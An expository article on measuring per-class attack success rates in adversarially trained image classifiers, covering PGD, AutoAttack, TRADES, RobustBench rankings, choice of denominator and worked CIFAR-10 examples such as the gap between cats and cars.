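# Per-class attack success rates as a measure of stability in adversarially trained classifiers

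## Adversarial attacks, adversarial training and the usual average score

An adversarial attack makes a small, deliberate change to an input so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Researchers usually measure a model's resistance to such attacks as an average over every example in a test set. The per-class attack success rate instead measures, for each category, the share of correctly classified examples that an attack causes the model to misclassify. Two models with almost the same average can have very different per-class rates, because one may resist attacks in categories where the other is vulnerable. Much of the published work concerns image classifiers, and a large part of it uses a single dataset, CIFAR-10.

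### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

A classifier assigns an input to one of a fixed list of categories, or classes. The CIFAR-10 dataset has ten: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. Its images are 32 pixels square, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. It computes one score, called a logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest score. The test set has 10,000 images not used in training, 1,000 from each class, so every class has the same weight in an average over the whole set.

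To build an adversarial example, an attacker starts from an image and looks for a perturbation, a list of 3,072 small changes, that moves the top score to a wrong class. The size of the perturbation is limited by a budget, written ε, because otherwise the attacker could replace the cat with a picture of a ship. The most common budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures a perturbation by its largest single change. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, so each value may move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the range, and all 3,072 may move at once. A red value of 120, for example, can end anywhere from 112 to 128. A person still sees a cat. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) note in *RobustBench* that researchers choose thresholds of this size so that the true label stays the same for every permitted change.

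A robustness figure is hard to interpret without its perturbation budget and norm. The same model will appear much more robust at a budget of 4/255 than at 8/255. The ℓ2 norm limits the overall length of the perturbation instead of its largest entry, so it defines a different test.

### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

Trying every permitted perturbation is out of the question, so attackers search. The standard search is projected gradient descent (PGD). It assumes an attacker who has the whole model and can compute how its loss, a number that grows as the model gives the true class less probability, responds to each colour value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the centre of both attack and defence. One step reads

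$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)$$

where $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ its true class, $\theta$ the model's weights, $L$ the loss, $\alpha$ the step size and $\Pi$ the projection back into the permitted region.

In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) trained on CIFAR-10 with colour values rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.031 (just under 8/255) and ten steps of 0.007. Suppose a red value starts at 0.500 and its gradient is positive, so that more red raises the loss. The sign function keeps only the gradient's direction, so the value moves the full step to 0.507. The other 3,071 values move by the same amount, each up or down according to its own gradient. If the gradient for the red value stays positive, that value reaches 0.528 after four steps. A fifth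 step would take it to 0.535, above the 0.531 that the budget allows, so the projection returns it to 0.531. Implementations also clip every value to the valid pixel range, as Durgule (2026) explains in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, so that the result remains an image.

Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better, but this proved too optimistic for testing other people's defences. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced many inflated robustness scores to two features of ordinary PGD, its fixed step size and its usual loss, cross-entropy. When a model gives the true class a probability very close to 1, the gradient of cross-entropy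 rounds to zero in computer arithmetic, so PGD has no direction to follow and the model appears robust merely because it is very confident.

Their remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- a version of PGD on cross-entropy that shortens its own step when progress stalls;
- the same method on a different loss, which divides the true class's lead by a gap between other scores, so that a model cannot hide behind large logits;
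- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction;
- Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients at all.

An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. Using different attacks matters because results can vary widely between them. One published defence kept 89.48% of test images correct under the first attack and none under the second. Croce and Hein retested 49 models and got a lower score than the original paper reported for all but one, with a drop of more than ten percentage points in 13 cases. The models trained with PGD held up comparatively well, with the score of Mądry's model falling from 47.04% to 44.04%.

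Even AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a failed attack may mean either that no adversarial example exists or that the search missed it. A stronger attack can only lower the score. Calculating exactly how many images a network classifies correctly under every permitted perturbation is NP-hard (no known method does it efficiently), even for very small networks.

### Adversarial training

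The most durable defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry and colleagues write this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner half, the maximum, is the attack. For each image, it searches for the perturbation δ within the budget that makes the loss as large as possible. The outer half is ordinary training, which adjusts the weights so that this worst-case loss is small on average. In practice the two alternate. For every batch of training images, the computer runs PGD against the current model, then updates the weights on the perturbed images with their original labels. According to Zhang and colleagues, the extra gradient computations mean that adversarial training typically takes more than ten times as much computation as normal training.

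If the worst-case loss on an image is small, no permitted perturbation can fool the model there. PGD only approximates the inner maximum, so the guarantee depends on how close PGD gets to it. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over all examples without distinguishing classes, so a lower loss on trucks can offset a higher loss on cats.

The main variant is TRADES, the method of Zhang and colleagues. Standard adversarial training compares the model's output on the perturbed image with the true label. The first term of the TRADES loss compares the output on the clean image with the true label, as normal training does. The second term is a penalty for the largest difference an attacker can produce between the outputs on the clean and perturbed images, and it doesn't use the label. If a model misclassifies a cat as a dog and its output stays the same under every perturbation, only the first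 term penalizes the mistake.

Zhang and colleagues used a weight to balance accuracy on untouched images against accuracy under attack. Raising it from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 increased accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 49.14% to 56.61% but reduced accuracy on untouched images from 88.64% to 84.92%.

### Clean accuracy, robust accuracy and the leaderboard

Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test examples that a model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share of all test examples that it classifies correctly both before and under attack. Suppose a model sees 20 images and gets 16 right. An attack then breaks 6 of the 16. Clean accuracy is 16/20, or 80%, and robust accuracy is 10/20, or 50%. The 4 images that were wrong from the start count against the model in both figures, although the attacker did nothing to earn them. (An attack success rate looks only at the 16.)

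*How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) reports that XCiT-S12, an adversarially trained vision transformer, correctly classifies 9,006 of 10,000 images. RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues launched in 2020, lists the same model at 90.06% clean and 56.14% robust accuracy. So the model still classified 5,614 of those 9,006 images correctly under AutoAttack and misclassified the other 3,392.

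RobustBench exists because researchers used to test their own defences with whatever attack they chose. It fixes the perturbation budget at 8/255 for its main CIFAR-10 list and runs AutoAttack on every entry. It excludes models that have zero gradients, give random outputs or solve an optimisation problem for each prediction, because these features tend to defeat the attack without making the model more robust. If another attack lowers a model's accuracy further than AutoAttack does, the list shows the lower figure in a separate "best known" column. It then ranks models by that single percentage.

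In April 2026 the list held 98 defended models, none from later than 2024. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, puts the averages for 98 models on this list at 87.49% clean and 53.44% robust accuracy. A few rows show the range:

| Position | Model | Clean | AutoAttack | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WideResNet-94-16, trained with 300 million extra synthetic images | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
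| 2 | The same type of network with an added operation, MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| 67 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% | 53.08% |
| 79 | Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| 99 | Normally trained network, for comparison | 94.78% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The second row shows why small differences need caution. MeanSparse is an operation inserted into an already trained model, and under AutoAttack it seemed to raise the leader's score by 1.5 points. An attack adapted to the operation erased that gain and left the score slightly below where it started. Bunzel uses the AutoAttack column and still calls the MeanSparse model the most robust. The leaderboard itself ranks models by the best-known figure, which is the safer order to follow.

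The best score on this measure has improved since 2021, when it was 66.56%. The current top entry classifies 9,368 images correctly before the attack and 7,371 after it, a loss of 1,997. Its ranking would be the same whether those images were spread evenly, at about 200 per class, or mostly in three or four classes. The leaderboard has columns for architecture, extra data and venue, but not for per-class results.

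### The first reports by class

Two groups raised the matter in October 2020. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) noted that earlier papers had mainly reported averages over all classes. They argued that this could give a false sense of security, because an attacker can target the weakest class, which in a self-driving car might be "human". They wrote down their experimental plan before running most of the experiments, then compared datasets, network designs and training settings, plotting how far each class lay above or below the model's average.

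In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) trained one network design both normally and adversarially, and charted the error of each CIFAR-10 class with and without an attack. In their abstract, they reported that one adversarially trained model had 67% robust accuracy for automobiles but 17% for cats. They named the problem "robust fairness" and proposed that a good model should have roughly equal error in every class, both on clean images and under attack.

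Other studies followed within a year. *GF-Score* (2026), which proposes its own class-by-class robustness score, credits Benz and colleagues with the first empirical account and cites a paper from the 2021 KDD data-mining conference that found the pattern of weak classes to be systematic. By 2021 the RobustBench paper included a class-by-class chart of models from its collection, but the public ranking still used the average.

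These early reports mostly gave accuracy or error per class. Xu and colleagues' figures and the RobustBench chart both use every test image of the class as the denominator, so a cat image that the model already misclassified as a dog counts the same as one that it misclassified only under attack.

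## The attack success rate of a single class

The attack success rate (ASR) of a class is the share of its correctly classified images that the model misclassifies after an attack. To compute it for cats, a tester runs the model on unperturbed cat images, attacks only those that the model classifies as cats, and divides the number that end up in a wrong class by the number attacked.

### The formula and its link to robust accuracy

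Suppose a test set holds $n_k$ examples of class $k$. The model classifies $c_k$ of them correctly, and $r_k$ of those stay correct under attack. The attack success rate of the class is

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = \frac{c_k - r_k}{c_k}$$

The clean accuracy of the class is $A_k = c_k/n_k$ and its robust accuracy is $R_k = r_k/n_k$. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by $n_k$ turns it into $(A_k - R_k)/A_k$, which rearranges to

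$$R_k = A_k\,(1 - \mathrm{ASR}_k)$$

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) gives the same identity for a whole test set. The identity works for a single class because all three counts can come from that class alone.

Robust accuracy for cats is 48% if a model recognises 60% of cats and the attack succeeds on 20% of those, but also if the model recognises 96% and the attack succeeds on half of those. The 48% alone doesn't show whether the model is bad at recognising cats or good at it but easy to fool.

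*What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* gives a small example with real counts. It is part of the documentation for TextAttack, an open-source library for attacking text classifiers. The model is an LSTM, an older type of neural network for text, trained to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. The attack, DeepWordBug, changes a few characters to resemble a typing error. Before the attack, the model classified 157 of 200 reviews correctly and 43 incorrectly, a clean accuracy of 78.5%. The library then attacked the 157 correctly classified reviews, succeeding on 128 and failing on 29.

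The ASR is therefore 128/157, or 81.5%, and the accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%. The identity gives the same accuracy under attack, 0.785 × (1 − 0.815) = 0.145.

These figures combine both classes. To get a rate for each class, a tester would sort the 157 reviews by their true class before counting the successes. If 80 were positive and 77 negative, the 128 successes might include 53 positive and 75 negative reviews. The rates would be 66% for positive reviews and 97% for negative ones.

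TextAttack skips the 43 misclassified reviews because the model gets them wrong without an attack. *SoundBreak* (2026), a study of audio attacks on models that combine several kinds of input, also excludes answers that were wrong before the attack, because counting the model's ordinary errors would inflate the success rate. Excluding these errors matters more for a single class than for the whole test set, since they can be several times as common in one class as in another.

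The numerator depends on which attack the tester runs. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a set of recommendations for testing defences, advises testers who run several attacks to score each example by the model's worst result under any of them. Suppose a model correctly classifies 100 cat images and two attacks each succeed on 40, with 25 images in common. Together they succeed on 55, so the ASR is 55%, while either attack alone would give 40%. AutoAttack scores images by the same rule. The overlap between attacks may differ from class to class, so a tester who reports only the best attack could identify the wrong class as the weakest.

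### What to divide by

Many papers divide by all examples instead. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) defines the ASR as the share of the whole dataset for which the attack causes a misclassification within the budget. An example that the model already gets wrong meets that condition with no perturbation. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) also divides by the size of the dataset and counts every example that the model misclassifies after the attack.

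With the 200 film reviews, the choice of what to count and what to divide by gives three different rates:

| Counted as a success | Divided by | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the attack made wrong | Reviews correct before the attack | 128/157 | 81.5% |
| All reviews wrong after the attack | All reviews | 171/200 | 85.5% |
| Reviews that the attack made wrong | All reviews | 128/200 | 64.0% |

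The 85.5% is 100% minus the accuracy under attack, so reporting both adds no information. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), which also divides by all samples, acknowledges that its ASR carries the same information as robust accuracy.

The 64% is the boundary error, the share of all examples that the model classifies correctly but an attacker can make it misclassify. Xu and colleagues define robust error as clean error plus boundary error, which here is 21.5% + 64% = 85.5%. Dividing the boundary error by the clean accuracy gives an attack success rate of 64/78.5 = 81.5% over correctly classified examples.

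Dividing by all examples can give an attack success rate above zero even when the perturbation budget is zero. The attacker can then change nothing, yet the rate for the film reviews is still 21.5%, because the classifier gets 43 of the 200 wrong without any attack. Cinà and colleagues warn that curves of robust accuracy against budget do not allow a fair comparison between models with different clean accuracy, because the curves start at different points, but their own definition of ASR has the same weakness.

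Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy (2024) chose the ASR over robust accuracy for this reason in *RobustBlack*, although their version counts every change of prediction, even when the original prediction was wrong. They point out that the ASR and robust accuracy add up to 100% when a model classifies every unperturbed example correctly. In that case, all the rates in the table above would also be equal. The lower a class's clean accuracy, the more these rates can differ.

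The choice of denominator can reverse the order of two classes. Suppose a model recognises 60 of 100 birds and 90 of 100 horses, and an attack makes it misclassify 12 of those 60 birds and 40 of those 90 horses. Among all images, the model gets 52% of birds and 50% of horses wrong after the attack, so birds look slightly weaker. Among the images it recognised before the attack, it gets 20% of birds and 44% of horses wrong, so horses look much weaker.

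From here on, ASR means the rate over correctly classified examples unless the text states another denominator.

### Turning published error rates into success rates

Papers on class differences often report error rates, and the identity turns them into success rates. With errors in per cent,

$$\mathrm{ASR}_k = \frac{\text{robust error}_k - \text{clean error}_k}{100 - \text{clean error}_k}$$

Xu and colleagues give both errors for the two CIFAR-10 classes that a normally trained model finds hardest, cat and dog, and the two it finds easiest, car and ship. ("Car" is their name for the automobile class.) The model is a PreAct-ResNet18, a fairly small image network, which they trained with PGD and attacked with PGD at a budget of 8/255. The last two columns below follow from their figures:

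| Class | Clean error | Robust error | Boundary error | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 34.8% | 82.7% | 47.9% | 73% |
| Dog | 26.9% | 66.4% | 39.5% | 54% |
| Car | 6.1% | 34.3% | 28.2% | 30% |
| Ship | 6.4% | 40.8% | 34.4% | 37% |

The model correctly classified 652 of the 1,000 cats in the test set without an attack (a clean error of 34.8%) and 173 under attack (a robust error of 82.7%). The attack therefore caused the model to misclassify 479 of the 652, an attack success rate of about 73%.

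The attack succeeded on 395 of the 731 dogs the model had recognised and 344 of the 936 ships. These counts differ by only 51 images, so the boundary errors are 5 points apart. The attack success rates, 54% and 37%, are 17 points apart because the model had recognised far fewer dogs than ships.

The paper's results are not fully consistent. In the running text, the clean and robust errors for cats are 32.8% and 82.4%, which would make the ASR 74%. In the abstract, cars have 93% clean and 67% robust accuracy, which would make their ASR 28% instead of 30%. Differences of one or two points do not matter next to the gap of more than 40 points between cats and cars, but they would matter when comparing two similar models. The averages over all ten classes in the running text, a clean error of 15.5% and a robust error of 56.4%, correspond to a pooled ASR of about 48%, which is well below the figure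 for cats and well above the figure for cars.

Xu and colleagues trained the same network normally for comparison. Its clean errors were lower in all four classes, from 1.8% for cars to 11.3% for cats, but its robust error was 100% in every class. Every ASR is therefore 100%, whichever denominator one uses. The attack at this budget is too strong to show any difference in stability between the normally trained model's classes, though a smaller budget might show one.

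Compared with that baseline, adversarial training lowered the robust error by 17.3 points for cats and 65.7 for cars. It lowered the ASR by about 27 points for cats and 70 for cars. The two measures differ more for cats, largely because training also raised their clean error from 11.3% to 34.8%. Robust error combines the gain in stability with this loss of accuracy, while the ASR is calculated only on the 652 cats that the adversarially trained model still classifies correctly without an attack. Those may well be the easier cats, so some of the improvement in ASR could come from the change in which cats are counted.

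The conversion is exact only if robust accuracy counts only examples that are classified correctly both before and under attack. Some testers instead attack every example and measure accuracy on all of them. The attack can then accidentally correct an example that was misclassified before. If this happens to $g_k$ examples of the class, the tester counts $r_k + g_k$ correct examples instead of $r_k$, and the calculated rate is too low by $g_k/c_k$. Among the film reviews, 4 such examples would raise the count from 29 to 33 and lower the calculated ASR from 81.5% to 79.0%.

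Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured the size of this error in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They ran 19 attacks on each of 36 image models and computed the ASR both from individual images and from the two accuracies. Over the 684 combinations, the calculation from accuracies was 3.09 points too low on average, with a standard deviation of 1.93 points, but it still ranked the models consistently.

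Their attacks use no information about the model. One of them lays a pattern of geometric shapes over the picture, which may happen to correct a wrong prediction. PGD steers each image away from its true class, so it should do this less often. Xu and colleagues also define robust error so that these corrections don't affect it. An example counts as an error if any permitted perturbation, including no change at all, produces a wrong answer. Their table should therefore convert to attack success rates with little error, but converting a table of accuracies under blur, noise or masks needs more caution.

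### The class attacked and the class produced

The per-class ASR groups attacks by the true class of the image, called the source class, regardless of which wrong label the classifier outputs. A successful attack that makes the classifier label a cat as a dog therefore counts towards the ASR for cats. Attacks can also be grouped by the wrong label, called the target class. The source class matters to an attacker who wants a stop sign to go unrecognised, while the target class matters to one who wants a face-recognition camera to identify them as a particular employee.

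Sun, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Robust Fairness via Balance Adversarial Training*, used a confusion matrix to measure how often attacks moved images out of and into each class on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. The matrix has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class. After an attack of fixed strength, the diagonal cell in the cat row counts the cat images still classified correctly, and the other cells in that row count the cat images misclassified as each other class. The dog column counts all images classified as dogs, whatever their true class. Sun and colleagues also measured how hard each source class was to attack by the average number of small PGD steps needed to change the prediction. Classes that needed fewer steps tended to have lower robust accuracy.

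Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, published the complete cat row for a network trained with TRADES. It shows how the model classified the 1,000 cat test images:

| Predicted class | Before the attack | Under attack | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 18 | 34 | +16 |
| Automobile | 4 | 16 | +12 |
| Bird | 43 | 82 | +39 |
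| Cat (correct) | 710 | 262 | −448 |
| Deer | 38 | 113 | +75 |
| Dog | 88 | 254 | +166 |
| Frog | 64 | 139 | +75 |
| Horse | 15 | 53 | +38 |
| Ship | 6 | 14 | +8 |
| Truck | 14 | 33 | +19 |

The ASR for cats is 448/710, or 63%. The attack was a modified PGD that exaggerates the differences between the model's logits before computing the loss, which helps when the model's probabilities are spread over several classes. Ordinary PGD left 294 cats correctly classified instead of 262, for an ASR of 59%. For automobiles, the modification lowered robust accuracy only from 80.6% to 80.0%.

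Under attack, the model most often misclassified cats as dogs. It did so for 254 cats, but it had already classified 88 cats as dogs before the attack, so the 254 are not all successful attacks. The net increase of 166 is 37% of the 448 successful attacks on cats. The five animal classes other than cat, including dog, gained 393 (88%), and the four vehicle classes gained 55.

Even these net changes do not track individual images. If the model labels a cat as a frog before the attack and as a dog after it, the dog count rises by one, although the model never recognised that cat. To find out how the model labelled the 448 cats it stopped recognising, a tester has to store the model's predictions for every image from before and after the attack.

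Tian and colleagues also tested whether cat images misclassified as dogs under attack would be misclassified as something else if the model had no dog class. In one experiment, the attack made the model classify 200 cat images as dogs. After the researchers removed every dog image from the training set and retrained the model, 119 of the 200 resisted the attack. Those images had been vulnerable because a similar class was present, so a class's ASR depends on the other classes in the dataset as well as on the class itself. The same cat images could have a lower rate in a dataset with no dogs.

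A column of the matrix leads to a different measure. Medi, Grabinski and Keuper (2024), in *Towards Class-wise Robustness Analysis*, define the class false positive score of class $j$ as

$$\mathrm{CFPS}_j = \frac{\text{examples of other classes that the model assigns to } j}{\text{all misclassified examples}}$$

The scores of all classes add up to 100%, so in a ten-class dataset each would be 10% if wrong predictions were spread evenly across the classes. When the model misclassifies a cat as a dog, the error raises the score of dog, not cat.

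Medi and colleagues computed the score for robust CIFAR-10 models of six architectures. On clean images, bird, deer and dog had low accuracy but also low scores, which means that the models seldom mistook other classes for them. Airplane and cat had high scores. Under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255, deer had the fewest correct classifications, while a large share of the errors on other classes were predictions of cat. They then ran targeted attacks at a budget of 2/255. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model outputs a class chosen in advance, and this happened more often for cat than for deer.

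They suggest that cat photographs vary so much that the region of images a model classifies as cat has a complicated shape and lies close to images of many other classes. Their experiments do not test this conjecture. The results also differ from those of Sun and colleagues, who found that the classes with the lowest robust accuracy tended to attract the most adversarial examples. In the work of Medi and colleagues, deer was the least robust class under attack, but cat attracted the most errors. Researchers also disagree about which source class is weakest. Tian and colleagues found that it was cat for each of the four training methods they attacked with PGD.

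The class false positive score is limited because it measures a share of errors, not an attack success rate. A model that misclassifies 1,000 images, 200 of them as cats, has a score of 20% for cat. A model that misclassifies 4,000 images, 800 of them as cats, has the same score, although it mistakes four times as many images for cats. The score under attack also includes errors the model made before the attack, so it does not isolate the attack's effect.

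Targeted attacks more directly measure how easily a classifier can be made to output a particular class. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) built one fixed pattern for each target class and added it to every test image, without access to the models they attacked. They report that seven families of CIFAR-10 classifiers then output the target class an average of 98.45% of the time for truck, 96.33% for cat, 95.63% for car, 90.56% for horse and 90.05% for dog.

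Dog has the lowest success rate of the target classes here, although it was the most common wrong answer for Tian's cat images. The two results are compatible because a cat image needs little change for the model to classify it as a dog, while the fixed pattern must also make the model classify trucks and ships as dogs. The differences between target classes are also small compared with those between models. For dog, the success rate ranged from 80.70% on one family of networks to 98.16% on another.

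These percentages are not comparable to the ASRs of adversarially trained models. The researchers attacked normally trained models, with a budget of 32/255, four times the usual one for CIFAR-10. They also counted every perturbed test image that the model assigned to the target class, including images that already belonged to it. With ten equally large classes, a pattern that changed no predictions would still score about 10% on a model that classified everything correctly. A stricter count would leave out images of the target class and images that the model assigned to it before the attack.

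A full account would give a success rate for every pair of source and target. CIFAR-10 has 90 such pairs, from airplane to automobile through to truck to ship. Let $\mathrm{ASR}_{k\to j}$ be the share of correctly classified examples of class $k$ that an attacker can turn into class $j$. If the attacks find every adversarial example that exists, then

$$\max_{j \neq k}\, \mathrm{ASR}_{k\to j} \;\le\; \mathrm{ASR}_k \;\le\; \sum_{j \neq k} \mathrm{ASR}_{k\to j}$$

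Suppose an attacker can make a classifier label 50% of correctly recognised cats as dogs, 30% as frogs and none as any other class. The ASR for cats is 50% if every cat that can be labelled a frog can also be labelled a dog, and 80% if the two groups do not overlap. The overall rate for a source class therefore cannot show how much control an attacker has over the resulting label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues make a similar distinction for perturbation size, between the average over all pairs and the most difficult pair.

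In network security, the source class can matter more than the average. A traffic classifier labels each connection as normal or as some kind of attack, and an intruder wants malicious traffic to go undetected. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (2026) therefore reports an "evasion ASR" that covers only the attack classes. The average evasion ASR ranged from 39% on the NSL-KDD dataset to 78% on CIC-IDS-2018 when adversarial examples built on one model were used against another.

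This rate still doesn't distinguish between wrong classes. If the classifier mistakes one kind of attack for another, the evasion counts as a success, even though the system would still raise an alarm. A rate that counted only malicious traffic classified as normal would better reflect the intruder's goal.

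## Stability and accuracy as separate properties

A prediction is stable if no perturbation within the budget changes it, whether or not it is correct. A model can therefore be accurate on a class without being stable, or the reverse. The attack success rate covers only images that the model classifies correctly before the attack, so it doesn't require a definition of a successful attack on a misclassified image. Researchers who include misclassified images have defined success on them in different ways.

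### Three definitions of a successful attack

Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, grouped the definitions in the literature by what they compare with the model's output on the perturbed input. Let $x$ be the original input, $x'$ the perturbed one, $h$ the classifier and $c$ the true label.

- **Prediction change**, $h(x') \neq h(x)$: the output differs from the model's own output on the original.
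- **Corrupted instance**, $h(x') \neq c(x)$: the output differs from the true label of the original.
- **Error region**, $h(x') \neq c(x')$: the output differs from the true label of the perturbed input.

Suppose a model misclassifies a photograph of a cat as a dog before any attack. The definitions then disagree about what counts as a success:

| What the perturbed image shows | Model's output | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
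|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Dog | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cat | Frog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cat | Cat | Yes | No | No |
| Dog | Dog | No | Yes | No |

In the top row, the attack achieves nothing, but two of the definitions count it as a success because the model was already wrong. In the third row, the perturbation corrects the model's mistake, and only prediction change counts this as a success. The bottom row requires a budget large enough to turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, and 8/255 is too small for that.

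The three definitions agree when the model classifies the original input correctly and the perturbation does not change the true label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues argue that both conditions nearly hold for accurate classifiers and small perturbations, so the choice of definition makes little difference. This is reasonable for a model with 95% clean accuracy in every class, but less so for the weak classes of an adversarially trained model. Xu and colleagues' model, for example, misclassified more than a third of cat images before any attack.

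For a correctly classified image, $h(x)$ and $c(x)$ are the same label, so the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions give the same test. The ASR is therefore the rate of prediction change among correctly classified examples, which is why it is read as a measure of stability. Testers can seldom apply the error-region definition directly. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) points out that the perturbed inputs are usually unlabelled. Testers instead assume that the original label still applies.

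### Natural error plus boundary error

Crossing accuracy with stability sorts the images of a class into four groups. Here are invented counts for 100 cats:

| | No perturbation changes the output | Some perturbation changes the output |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before the attack | 30 | 30 |
| Wrong before the attack | 12 | 28 |

*When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?* (2020) calls a classifier "robust" at an input if the output is the same for every permitted perturbation, and "astute" if that output is also correct. The classifier in the table is robust at 42 cats and astute at 30, the count in the top left cell. Astuteness is the same quantity as robust accuracy, and with a perturbation budget of zero it is clean accuracy.

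Zhang and colleagues base TRADES on a related identity:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob}} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat}} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy}}$$

The robust error is the sum of the natural error (another name for clean error) and the boundary error. In the example, the model gets 40 cats wrong without an attack and an attacker can break 30 more, so the robust error is 40% + 30% = 70%. The identity holds because every image that the model fails on under attack was either wrong already or correct and breakable, and no image can be both. Since this is true image by image, it is also true within each class:

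$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rob},k} = \mathcal{R}_{\text{nat},k} + \mathcal{R}_{\text{bdy},k} = (1 - A_k) + A_k\,\mathrm{ASR}_k$$

The boundary error must include only correctly classified examples. Zhang and colleagues write this condition into their definition as $f(X)Y > 0$, where the two classes are labelled −1 and +1 and the sign of the score $f(x)$ is the prediction. Xu and colleagues adapted the identity to single classes, but their printed formula for the boundary error omits the condition and gives the probability that some perturbation changes the sign of $f(x)$, whether or not that sign was right. That formula counts the 28 unstable mistakes twice, once as natural errors and once as boundary errors. The boundary error becomes 58% and its sum with the natural error 98%, although the model fails on only 70 cats.

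The sum can exceed 100%. Xu and colleagues' normally trained model had a natural error of 11.3% for cats. If an attacker could change its prediction on every cat, the printed formula would give a robust error of 111.3%.

This slip does not affect the paper's table of results, which lists natural and robust errors, because the boundary error is the robust error minus the natural error. It also does little harm in training, because the TRADES penalty, which ignores the label, is only an upper bound on the boundary error. It can therefore include the 28 unstable mistakes, which an equation for the boundary error would have to exclude.

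### The gap between cats and cars

In Xu and colleagues' adversarially trained model, the robust error is 82.7% for cats and 34.3% for cars, a gap of 48.4 points. Robust error is the sum of natural error and boundary error, so the gap can be divided between them. Natural errors of 34.8% for cats and 6.1% for cars account for 28.7 points, and boundary errors of 47.9% and 28.2% account for the other 19.7. On this reading, about three-fifths of the cats' disadvantage comes from errors the model makes without any attack.

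The attack success rates are 73% for cats and 30% for cars. This gap of about 43 points makes stability look like the larger problem.

The readings differ because boundary error divides by all 1,000 images of a class, while an attacker can only break the ones that the model gets right, which are 652 cats and 939 cars. If cats were as stable as cars, with an ASR of 30%, their boundary error would be 19.6%. That is 8.6 points lower than the boundary error of cars, because there are fewer correctly classified cats to break. The actual boundary error of cats is 28.3 points higher than 19.6%. The 19.7-point difference between the classes is therefore the 28.3 points added by cats' weaker stability, minus the 8.6 points removed by the model's poorer recognition of cats.

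One can also start from the cars' robust accuracy of 65.7% and change one property at a time until it reaches the cats' 17.3%. The result depends on the order:

| Way of splitting the 48.4 points | Accuracy | Stability |
|---|---|---|
| Natural error and boundary error | 28.7 | 19.7 |
| Lower the clean accuracy, then raise the ASR | 20.1 | 28.3 |
| Raise the ASR, then lower the clean accuracy | 7.6 | 40.8 |

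None of these splits is uniquely correct, because robust accuracy is the product of the two properties, not their sum. For some of the lost images, either weakness alone would have been enough to cause the error, and each method assigns these images by its own rule. The identity assigns them all to accuracy, since an image that the model misclassifies before the attack cannot count as a boundary error.

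The boundary error is the share of all cat photographs that the classifier labels correctly but an attacker can make it mislabel. For judging how far to trust a correct "cat" output when someone may be tampering with the input, the ASR is the more useful figure.

The problem nearly disappears for classes with similar clean accuracy. In Xu and colleagues' model, the natural error was 6.1% for cars and 6.4% for ships. The two classes' robust errors differ by 6.5 points, of which 6.2 are boundary error, and their attack success rates differ by 6.7 points.

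### Constant classifiers and stable mistakes

A classifier that outputs "cat" for every input is perfectly stable. On the CIFAR-10 test set, it gets all 1,000 cats right and every other image wrong, so its clean accuracy is 10%. No attack can change its output, so its attack success rate (ASR) for cats is 0%. The other nine classes have no correctly classified images, so their ASR is 0/0, which is undefined. The pooled ASR, computed over all correctly classified images, is 0/1,000, or 0%, which is the best possible score. Averaging the per-class ASRs also gives 0% if undefined classes are skipped.

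*Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples* (2017) observes that only a constant classifier can be stable at every input. Any other classifier has a decision boundary and is unstable at inputs close enough to it. The paper therefore requires stability only around inputs that occur in the data.

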